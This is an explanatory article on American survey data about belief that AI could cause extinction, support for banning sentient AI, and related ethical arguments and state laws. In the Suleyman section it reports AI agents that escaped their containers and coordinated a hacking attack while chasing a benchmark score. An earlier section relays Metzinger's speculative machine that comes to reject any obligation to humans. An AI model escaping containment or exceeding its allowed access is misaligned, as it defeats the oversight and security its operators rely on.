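# Public belief that AI may cause human extinction, and support for banning sentient AI

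## What the surveys ask about extinction, bans and subservience

In surveys of adults in the United States, about half of those with an opinion agree that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause human extinction, and majorities of them favour banning the development of sentient AI and think AI should be subservient to humans. Sentient AI is AI that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Most of the figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which researchers at the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, first ran in late 2021 and repeated in 2023 and 2024. In mid-2023 they also ran a separate supplement on AI safety.

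The institute has its own views on these questions. Its founders announced it in *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) as a think tank for expanding the "moral circle", the boundary around the beings whose interests people take into account. The institute says in *Our Perspective* that every sentient being belongs in the innermost circle, whatever its species or the material of its mind, and that legal rights are an important way to achieve this. Most of the institute's current work concerns digital minds.

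It is hard to say which way such views would bias a survey about bans, because someone who cares about the welfare of machines could favour a ban to prevent their suffering or oppose it as hostile to a new kind of being. As precautions, the researchers registered their methods in advance and published their data and code. They also registered forecasts of the first wave's results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the public gave sentient AIs more moral consideration than the team had expected.

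### The three statements

Respondents do not answer open questions about these matters. They rate how far they agree with fixed statements, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, print in full:

- "AI is likely to cause human extinction."
- "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs."
- "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans."

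The extinction statement is a forecast with no date or mechanism, and it doesn't define "likely" as a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may be badly frightened and still disagree with it. Extinction is also only one kind of existential risk, a term for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The statement would be false if AI took over and left people alive but powerless, even though that would count as an existential catastrophe.

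The ban statement expresses a policy preference, and the AIMS team based it partly on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. It covers development worldwide but does not specify how long the ban would last or how an inspector would recognise sentience in a machine.

Subservience is the norm that AIs should serve humans and rank below them. The researchers took the idea from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's 2010 work on robots as slaves. Their statement does not mention sentience, so one respondent may agree while thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner, and another may be thinking of a machine that suffers.

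The researchers defined some words on screen. They described "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, existing now or in the future, and gave examples such as problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains. They defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". They did not define "extinction" or "subservient". Pauketat and colleagues explain in the 2021 report that they left some familiar terms undefined to spare respondents effort and to avoid imposing their own meanings.

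The 2021 questionnaire did not include the extinction statement, and neither did the main 2023 wave, which repeated that questionnaire. The 2023 supplement includes all three statements, so it is the dataset for studying how belief in extinction relates to the other two attitudes.

### Why none of the three entails another

A forecast does not yield a policy by itself. To get from "extinction is likely" to "ban sentience", a person must also believe that sentience adds to the danger and that a ban would reduce it. The inference fails in the other direction too, since a person can want the ban purely for the machines' sake. A view about who should serve whom settles neither what will happen nor what governments should forbid. All eight combinations of answers are coherent, as these invented people show:

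| Extinction likely? | Ban sentience? | AI subservient? | Someone who could hold this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A voter who thinks machines with feelings would rebel, and wants obedient ones without feelings |
| Yes | Yes | No | A pacifist who fears AI, thinks it wrong to create beings that suffer, and rejects servitude of any kind |
| Yes | No | Yes | An engineer who expects the danger to come from capable machines that feel nothing, and wants them under firm command |
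| Yes | No | No | A futurist who expects machines to replace humanity and does not mind |
| No | Yes | Yes | A shop owner who finds talk of extinction silly, but wants tools to stay tools |
| No | Yes | No | An animal advocate who worries about suffering machines and not about dangerous ones |
| No | No | Yes | An enthusiast who wants research left alone and a robot butler at the end of it |
| No | No | No | A science fiction fan who looks forward to sentient machines as equals |

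### Sentience, intelligence and autonomy

The engineer's position depends on distinguishing feeling from ability, as researchers routinely do. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) lists problem solving and memory as intelligent capacities and planning and moral judgement as agentic ones, and treats sentience separately. A chess program can beat any grandmaster without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything, while a mouse can feel pain despite lacking that ability. Autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, is distinct from both, since a machine could choose its own goals without enjoying any of them.

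Survey respondents may not separate sentience from autonomy or intelligence. In pilot studies reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant. People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. They ranked pain, pleasure and moods as central to sentience, but also included free will and human-like intelligence. These answers describe sentience much more broadly than the AIMS definition does.

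The same team then tested whether describing an AI as autonomous makes people more likely to think it can feel, and the reverse. They told 254 people about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In one version, Corion could switch itself on at will and drop its calculations to read about wind and heat; in the other, it could do nothing unprompted. Those who read the autonomous version rated Corion's capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, with 256 people, Corion either took intense pleasure in a cool breeze or felt nothing. Those who read the version with feelings rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher.

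These were reactions to a story about one assistant, whereas AIMS respondents saw a definition of sentience. Still, some people who support the sentience ban are probably objecting, at least in part, to a machine with a will of its own. If so, fear of AI would give them a reason to support the ban that the definition alone does not.

### From answers to percentages and means

Ipsos and other survey firms recruit AIMS respondents from online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. The samples follow census figures for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The researchers correct remaining mismatches by weighting. If the sample has too few people without a high school diploma, each of them counts as slightly more than one person. This procedure, known as raking, adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the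 traits match the census figures.

Weighting costs some precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size. The 1,099 respondents of the 2023 supplement are worth 1,082 unweighted ones. The 2021 sample fitted the census less well, so its 1,232 respondents are worth only 942. For a percentage near one half, the usual margin of error in the supplement is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,082) ≈ 0.03,

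or three percentage points either way. It is a little wider for percentages that leave some respondents out. The formula also assumes a random draw from the population, and panel members are volunteers. Errors from the choice of panel can be larger, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*, found when they put the same survey to two samples.

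For each statement, respondents choose among six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or pick "no opinion". The published percentages are the share of respondents with an opinion who at least "somewhat" agree. Leaving out people without an opinion makes agreement look higher than it is in the full sample. In 2021, about 14% had no opinion on subservience, and an average of 15% had none on the sentience ban and two similar bans. If 50 of 100 respondents agreed, 35 disagreed and 15 had no opinion, the published figure would be 59% (50 out of 85) rather than 50%.

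Means are calculated differently. In the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues scored the six answers as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and scored "no opinion" as 4 when they averaged statements into indices. They argued that leaving these people out would discard data and could bias the estimates if the undecided differ from everyone else. The drawback is that a person who has never thought about sentient machines gets the same score as one who has considered the matter and is neutral. The effect on an average is usually small. If the 50 people in the example all score 6 and the 35 all score 2, the mean is 4.35 without the undecided and 4.30 with them. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the main 2023 wave kept the 2021 method, apart from a small change in how people entered two estimates in years.

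Researchers often average responses to several related statements into an index, so that misreading one statement affects the result less. Indexes with similar names can combine different statements, so their contents need checking. The AI Caution index in the 2023 supplement combines the sentience ban with bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same supplement but averages the sentience ban with bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centres that could train it. Subservience has no index and is measured by a single statement.

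### Correlations and standardised coefficients

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1. Suppose five people score 1, 3, 5, 5 and 6 on the extinction statement and, in the same order, 3, 5, 3, 7 and 7 on the sentience ban. The means are 4 and 5. Multiply each person's distance from the first mean by the same person's distance from the second, and add up the products: 6 + 0 − 2 + 2 + 4 = 10. The squared distances add up to 16 for each statement, so

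*r* = 10 / √(16 × 16) ≈ 0.63.

The figure is not higher mainly because of the third person, who expects extinction and opposes the ban. By an old convention in psychology, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Pauketat and colleagues note in the supplement that effects in preregistered studies tend to be smaller, which suggests 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41 as more realistic benchmarks.

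A standardised coefficient measures how many standard deviations apart two people are, on average, on the ban if they are one standard deviation apart on extinction but match on everything else in the analysis. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean, and in the example it is 2 points for both statements. With extinction belief as the only predictor, the coefficient equals the correlation, 0.63. A person who scores 2 points higher on extinction then scores, on average, 1.25 points higher on the ban.

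If older people both feared AI more and supported bans more, age would account for part of the 0.63. Comparing people of the same age might then reduce the coefficient to 0.5, meaning that people who score two points higher on the extinction question score, on average, one point higher on the ban question. Bullock and colleagues treat coefficients below 0.20 as small and those above 0.50 as large. Even a large coefficient does not show that fear causes support for a ban, because an unmeasured general dislike of new technology could influence both answers.

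## Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium and the reasons for a ban

A proposal in Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) partly inspired the AIMS ban statement. Metzinger called for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of conscious experience on artificial hardware, because conscious machines might suffer in vast numbers. Bullock and colleagues credit "popular discourse" as a second inspiration, and there are other reasons to want such a ban. Some appeal to people who care little about machine welfare or think machines cannot have any.

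### What the moratorium would prohibit

Metzinger proposes a ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. The ban would cover a laboratory trying to build a conscious robot, as well as one that wanted only a better robot but knew its design might turn out to be conscious. Other AI research could continue, because Metzinger sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness. He also warns that a fairly stupid machine could suffer intensely.

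The moratorium's 2050 end date is provisional. Metzinger also demands research into artificial suffering, and the results could end the moratorium early, extend it or narrow it to particular kinds of experience. He concedes that this research is itself risky, because it might produce the first suffering machine or help malicious people cause suffering more effectively.

Metzinger's moratorium covers consciousness in general, while the open-ended AIMS ban covers only sentience. A machine that was aware of its surroundings but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would fall under the moratorium but not the AIMS ban. The stated purposes also differ. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, AIMS researchers Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) ask whether humanity should follow Metzinger and ban sentient AI "to preclude interaction", but his own aim is to prevent suffering,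 whether or not humans ever interact with the AI.

### The argument from suffering

Metzinger relies on two moral assumptions. One is that all sentient beings, and only they, have moral standing, so a machine's suffering counts whatever its material. The other is that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness. His argument then goes as follows:

1. No one should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
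2. Building conscious machines could cause an increase of that kind, an "explosion of negative phenomenology". Negative phenomenology means any experience that a being would avoid if it had the choice.
3. No one can work out how large the risk is, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware.
4. Running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical, so the research should stop until people understand much more.

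The second step depends on how many conscious machines there might be. Metzinger notes that about 108 billion humans have ever lived. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber people, or there might still be none many centuries from now. They could become so numerous because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, people can copy software and run it at high speed. If there were only a 1% chance of a trillion suffering programs, the expected number would be 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. A small probability is therefore not enough to rule out the concern, though Metzinger does not make this calculation himself because he thinks nobody knows what figures to use.

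Metzinger thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering. Natural selection shaped moods to spread genes, not to make animals happy, and suffering drove animals to learn. A machine might also learn faster if it had a distress signal it could not switch off, so commercial pressure could favour suffering in machines even if nobody wanted it.

Metzinger lists four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

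- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states are negative: they frustrate its preferences, and it wants them to end.
- It does not experience those states as representations inside its own mind, so it cannot distance itself from them. Metzinger's comparison is a window that one looks through and never at.

For now, Metzinger would treat every system with a conscious self-model, however rudimentary, as an object of moral concern, and he thinks nobody should create one on purpose. A narrower rule might let laboratories build conscious machines that lack one of the four conditions, since by his account such machines could not suffer. He thinks these designs deserve study, but he calls his list of conditions only a first working concept.

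### Other reasons for the same ban

Some people would ban sentient machines to protect humans. Metzinger describes a scenario, which he labels speculative, in which a suffering machine develops empathy, then a moral outlook, and finally a belief in its own dignity. It concludes that people who refuse to respect it are outside its moral community and that it owes them nothing. The machine would be dangerous even if its beliefs about itself were false. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) also recommends a moratorium until 2050, citing human disempowerment and geopolitical instability as well as AI suffering.

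Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and must stay that way. He worries that humans may find it impossible to control a very capable system that believes it has feelings and rights. He cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, all trying to maximise a benchmark score, escaped from their containers and coordinated a hacking attack to find useful information. He asks readers to imagine the same agents with a sense of unjust imprisonment. But the agents did all this without any such grievance, so the incident also suggests that AI systems can escape human control without believing they have been wronged. Suleyman has since added that conscious AI could compete with humans for resources, according to 600 WREC's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development* (2026).

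Sentient machines would also have moral claims on people. If a program can suffer, its owner may no longer be free to delete it or work it without pause. Suleyman expects a belief in AI rights to "shake the foundations of our society". *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* adds that creating conscious AI would be hard to reverse, because returning to a world without it would probably require some kind of violence. People could therefore support a ban either because they take these moral claims very seriously or because they resent them.

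Another reason for a ban is confusion about which machines deserve concern. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) recounts a 2015 argument by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that people who are unsure whether a system is conscious should treat it as though it might be. If the system feels nothing, people would give up real benefits unnecessarily, but ignoring the possibility could mean abusing a being that feels. One way to avoid both mistakes is not to build machines whose consciousness is in doubt. Schwitzgebel has also backed a milder remedy with another philosopher, Jeff Sebo, which the Digital Minds Newsletter describes as a design policy under which AI systems should evoke emotional reactions that fit their actual moral status.

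Other people object on religious grounds. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that when the sponsor of an Ohio bill on AI was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma reached a similar view without theology, telling a reporter that AI is a tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. If sentient AI is impossible, as these beliefs imply, a ban is unnecessary, but someone who holds them may still agree with the AIMS statement because they object to people trying to create it.

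### Objections to a ban

Rost doubts that machine consciousness is likely enough at present to call for precautionary rules. He writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Rost was discussing state laws on personhood, but his point applies equally to a moratorium. Metzinger could use the same survey to argue the opposite, since a one-in-four chance is high if the harm could be vast and irreversible. They disagree more about how much risk is acceptable than about how likely machine consciousness is.

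Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error, the mistake of ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing. If artefacts are not the kind of thing that can suffer, a moratorium protects no one. But Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether machines can suffer, so a critic has to show that they cannot, or that the chance is negligible.

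Enforcement would be difficult. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* notes that several groups in universities and companies openly aim to build conscious AI, and that rogue actors might do so too. It nonetheless considers a ban unlikely to set off a race, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. Krzanowski, however, writes that artefacts with consciousness-like capacities would arguably do many human tasks better. Metzinger's point about faster learning also suggests that violating a ban could bring an advantage.

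Metzinger does not expect much from governments either. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and he reports that the group deliberately cut artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents. He mainly blames industry lobbyists, who saw such topics as a threat to their marketing. He concludes that most of the responsibility falls on researchers themselves, which fits poorly with his proposal for a global ban.

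Defining the offence is also difficult. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) treats the lack of any reliable way to assess artificial experience as a reason for caution, but it would also make a ban hard to prosecute. One solution is to judge researchers by their intent, which grant applications and emails could help establish. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* takes roughly this approach, proposing a moratorium on research explicitly aimed at conscious AI. Such a rule would not require a test for consciousness, but it would not cover a company that created a sentient system by accident. Metzinger's wording, "knowingly risks", covers more cases, though applying it requires some agreement about which designs are risky.

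A ban could also prevent lives worth living. *From cacophony to hierarchy* raises the possibility that conscious AI could flourish. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) sketches how to build such an AI. The AI would still monitor itself and avoid harmful states, but these processes would run in the background, as breathing and heartbeat do in people. It would identify only with awareness itself, so it would not experience any bad state as its own. Metzinger considers this a possible path. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) is more sceptical that a machine could keep the useful function of pain without the suffering.

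The strength of this objection depends on whether one accepts Metzinger's assumption that preventing suffering comes first. Someone who values happiness equally could count the good lives of future machines among the "very good reasons" that his first step allows. Even then, a moratorium that ends in 2050 would only postpone those lives, while the AIMS ban might prevent them altogether.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

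American politicians have also taken up machine sentience, but with a different aim. Rost counted at least nine states whose legislatures had introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. His June 2026 list gives Tennessee's bill as pending, but the legislation tracker FastDemocracy records that it became law on 28 April. Ohio's *House Bill 469* is in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' website. Fox News describes the wording used in Idaho and Missouri.

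| State | What the measure does | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Became law in April 2026 |
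| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood | In House committee in April 2026, pending in June |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient and denies it legal status | Pending in June 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Deny legal status to 11 kinds of nonhuman entity, including AI | Pending in June 2026 |

In several states, AI was hardly the main subject. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it covers weather and astronomical objects as well as AI. Missouri state senator Joe Nicola complained that the White House had intervened in his separate bill against AI personhood and deepfakes, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

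None of this forbids developing a sentient machine, and the Ohio bill is the clearest case. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for Ohio legislators, says the bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or leading a business, and would require developers to put safety first in their designs. The bill (*Ohio House Bill 469*) declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". If Ohio passed the bill and later banned sentient AI, a prosecutor would struggle to bring a case, because state law would already deny that the machine was sentient.

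The laws also treat uncertainty differently than Metzinger does. He wants research to settle the question and would revise the moratorium as researchers learn more. Rost found no expiry date or scientific review in any of the state measures, and he suggests that legislatures add one, such as a ten-year limit after which they would have to vote again.

### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

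Suleyman began his campaign in August 2025 with *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025), in which he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which could persuade people that it has an inner life when it has none. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Suleyman urged developers to minimise "markers of consciousness" and to avoid AI that claims to feel guilt or jealousy. A month later, in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he dismissed debate about whether AI can truly be conscious as a distraction.

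His design rule and a ban on sentient AI would apply to different machines. A chatbot that feels nothing but pleads with its user not to switch it off would break the rule, though the ban would allow it. A factory controller that suffers without showing it would violate only the ban. A company could even comply with the rule by training a sentient system to hide its distress.

Suleyman also wrote that there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's AI. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, the philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited finds no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future. Both statements can be true, since Suleyman's is about existing systems and Long's is about later ones, but Long's point makes it harder to treat real consciousness as a distraction.

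By late 2026 Suleyman was talking about real consciousness in AI as well as its appearance. In his September essay he argued that consciousness is very likely biological, but also that AI must remain without it. In November he warned against trying to build conscious machines, according to Christopher (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*. Days later, Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious.

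This brings Suleyman close to Metzinger's conclusion, but the September essay calls for public debate and shared norms on the documents that companies use in training, rather than a ban. Its main target is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which leaves open whether Claude has moral status. The company Conscium also took a voluntary approach in 2025, with an open letter that asks for responsible research into conscious machines. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would ban systems based on their abilities rather than their capacity to feel.

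### What agreement with the ban leaves unknown

Respondents with any of these motives would tick the same box on the AIMS questionnaire. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, because it could come from someone who welcomes sentient machines or someone who thinks they are impossible.

Researchers could separate some of the reasons for supporting a ban with a follow-up question about a machine that can feel pleasure but never pain. A respondent who worries only about suffering should then drop the objection, while one who worries about control or human uniqueness should keep it. The AIMS ban statement has no such follow-up. Researchers can look for clues in how support for the ban varies with fear of AI and concern for its welfare, but they cannot tell from a respondent's agreement why that person supports it.

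## How many people hold each view: the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys

In November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,232 American adults. Of those with an opinion, 57.7% supported a ban on sentient AI. Support was slightly higher for global bans on AI-enhanced humans (63.4%) and robot-human hybrids (64.6%).

The 2021 questionnaire had no statement about extinction, but it had three about harm. Of respondents with an opinion, 69.2% agreed that robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations, 64.5% that they may be harmful to people in the United States, and 50.7% that they may be harmful to the respondent personally. These figures don't measure belief in extinction, because someone who expects AI to destroy jobs could agree with all three statements and still find the idea of extinction absurd.

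### What forecasters expected

Support for the ban was far higher than users of Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, had predicted. They forecast five of the survey's answers in early March 2022, after it had closed but before the team released the results. Their median estimate for the ban was 24.4%, as Pauketat reported in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022). The combined forecast of the 35 people who answered this question gave only a one-in-four chance that support would exceed 38%, according to Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022). That forecast scored −37.8, on a scale where treating every percentage as equally likely would have scored 0.

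| Question in the 2021 survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations (agree) | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Could robots/AIs ever be sentient? (yes) | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs (agree) | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Legal rights for sentient robots/AIs (agree) | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| The welfare of robots/AIs is one of the most important social issues (agree) | 3.7% | 30.3% |

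The forecasters were nearly right about how many people fear AI, but they badly underestimated how many would support a ban. They evidently did not expect so many worried people to support one. They also underestimated sympathy for AI, so they did not simply overestimate how friendly the public is towards it.

Part of the gap arises because the 57.7% excludes the 16.9% of respondents who had no opinion on the ban. Support among all respondents was about 48% (0.577 × 0.831), still twice the forecast.

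Some of the rest may come from acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. It seems unlikely that 30% of Americans with an opinion would have named robot welfare among the world's most important social issues if asked to list them. But most respondents with an opinion rejected legal rights, so they did not agree with everything.

The AIMS researchers erred in the same direction. Before seeing each result, they registered a range that they were 80% sure would contain it. If that confidence had been accurate, about 62 of the 77 ranges would have contained the result, but Pauketat counted 53. In 18 of the 24 misses, the researchers guessed too low. For example, they predicted between 7% and 20% for the importance of AI welfare.

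### Growing fear of harm in 2023

In spring 2023, the team gave the same questionnaire to 1,169 new respondents. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* uses their responses, and most of the percentages below come from an earlier version of that paper, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024).

| Statement (share agreeing, of those with an opinion) | 2021 | 2023 main wave |
|---|---|---|
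| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
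| Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| Legal rights for sentient robots/AIs | 37.2% | 37.7% |

The clearest change was a rise in agreement with the three statements about harm. Fear of personal harm grew most, by eight points, though it remained the least common of the three. If opinion had not changed, increases this large would occur in samples of this size less than 0.1% of the time.

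Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed may explain part of the increase. Respondents in 2023 did report seeing more stories and news about AI than those in 2021. But many other things happened between the two surveys, and the researchers advise caution about trends based on only two waves. Most attitudes changed little, and only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 showed a statistically significant change.

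### Did support for the ban rise?

Support for the sentience ban rose by 3.8 points, but whether to call this a real increase depends on how strict a test one applies. The researchers compared the average answers in the two waves and got a p-value of 0.046, which is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if opinion in the population had stayed the same. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so taken on its own, this increase would just pass.

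This comparison was one of 93. If nothing had changed between 2021 and 2023, about five of the 93 tests would still have given p-values below 0.05 by chance. The team therefore applied a correction that limits the false discovery rate to 10%, so that on average no more than 10% of the changes they declared significant would be false alarms.

The usual way to do this is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank. If a p-value of 0.046 came 46th in a list of 100, for example, the adjusted value would be

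0.046 × 100 / 46 = 0.100.

For the sentience ban, the adjusted value was 0.1005, and the limit was 0.1.

A p-value of 0.0995 would have been practically the same evidence, but the team would have called it significant. Either way, the evidence for an increase is modest. The 3.8-point gain is within the margin of error for the difference between two samples of this size, which is a little over four percentage points. The p-value is slightly more favourable because it is based on the average, which also reflects people moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", while the percentage does not.

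A short summary by Pauketat and colleagues lists support for bans on sentience-related technologies among the significant increases, but their full 2023 report describes it only as a change in the raw scores. The report's wording fits the single item on sentient AI better. Pauketat and colleagues found that the two samples in the 2024 wave differed substantially, so that wave does not clearly show whether support rose either.

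### Two figures for the same ban

The team put the same statement about banning sentient AI to two groups of people in 2023. In the AI safety supplement, which a separate group of 1,099 people answered a few weeks after the main wave, 69.5% of those with an opinion supported the ban, eight points more than in the main wave. Chance could explain a difference of about four points between two such samples, but it is unlikely to explain eight.

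The surrounding questions are a plausible cause. In the main wave, the ban appeared in random order among statements about protecting sentient machines, such as safeguards for their well-being in scientific research. The supplement focused on dangers to people, including extinction and loss of control. People may be more likely to support a ban after thinking about AI as a threat than after thinking about it as a possible victim.

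Support for the other two bans was also higher in the supplement, by 5.3 points for AI-enhanced humans and 4.5 points for robot-human hybrids. This fits the idea that the safety questions made people more cautious in general.

Events may also have contributed to the difference. At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement by prominent researchers and executives that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some supplement respondents would have seen the coverage, while most people in the main wave had answered before it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* mentions timing, the different questions and random variation as possible explanations, but nobody has separated their effects. Doing so would require randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half a different set of surrounding questions.

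The main-wave figure of 61.5% is the right one to compare with 2021 because the questionnaire was the same. Comparing 57.7% with 69.5% would show an increase of almost 12 points, much of which may come from the change of questionnaire. The 69.5% figure is better for comparisons with extinction belief because the same people answered both questions.

Many supporters of the ban were unsure whether AI could ever be sentient. In 2023, 38.2% of respondents said that it could be at some point, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said it never could. More people supported the ban than thought sentient AI was possible. Asked in a separate question when AI would become sentient, 20% said it already was, so in their view a ban could only prevent the development of more sentient AI.

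### How common is extinction belief?

In the supplement, 47.9% of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The margin of error is about three points, so the true share could be a slight majority or a little less than half. Many more, 72.4%, called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world today.

However, 57.2% of respondents agreed that "humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". This share and the share who agreed that AI may cause human extinction add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both statements. They may expect other people to use AI systems that humans control for mass killing, or they may have agreed with the two statements without comparing them. Only 27% of respondents trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions, according to Pauketat and colleagues.

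The supplement also repeated a YouGov poll question about how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Of all respondents, 51.5% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own poll that April. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a blog post presenting the results to policymakers, lists this figure beside the 47.9% and describes both as concern, although people can worry about extinction without thinking it likely.

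For this reason, one would expect far more people to be concerned about extinction than to call it likely. The reported gap was only about four points. The real gap is larger, because only the percentage for concern was calculated from a total that included people who were not sure. Some respondents may also have agreed that extinction is "likely" to express worry.

### What "likely" says about probability

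Suppose that everyone did use the word strictly, to mean a chance above 50%. The 47.9% who agreed would then put the chance somewhere between 50% and 100%, and the 52.1% who disagreed would put it somewhere between 0 and 50%. The lowest possible average is

0.479 × 50% + 0.521 × 0% ≈ 24%,

and the highest is

0.479 × 100% + 0.521 × 50% ≈ 74%.

The published percentage would therefore be the same whether the average American in the survey thought extinction rather improbable or the most probable outcome. Even under this strict reading, the only firm conclusion is that the median estimate was no higher than 50%, and sampling error makes that uncertain for the wider population.

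People use the word "likely" differently. One respondent might call a 30% chance of extinction likely because the stakes are so high, while another might want 90% before agreeing. The statement also has no time limit, so one person may be thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years. For these reasons, the 47.9% shouldn't be compared with a survey in which experts gave a probability of extinction by a certain year.

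The answers are more useful for comparing respondents. If two people understand "likely" in the same way, the one who agrees thinks extinction is more probable than the one who disagrees. Researchers can therefore test whether people who expect extinction are also more likely to support a ban, though differences in how people interpret "likely" will make the result less clear.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, could also inflate the figure. The supplement included a check for it on another topic. 71.0% agreed that they support government regulation that slows down AI development, and 36.7% agreed that they *oppose* it. If everyone had answered consistently, the two shares would total about 100%, but they total 107.7%. Averaging the 71.0% with the 63.3% who did not agree with the reversed statement gives a rough corrected figure of 67%, so acquiescence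 would have added about four points to the 71.0%.

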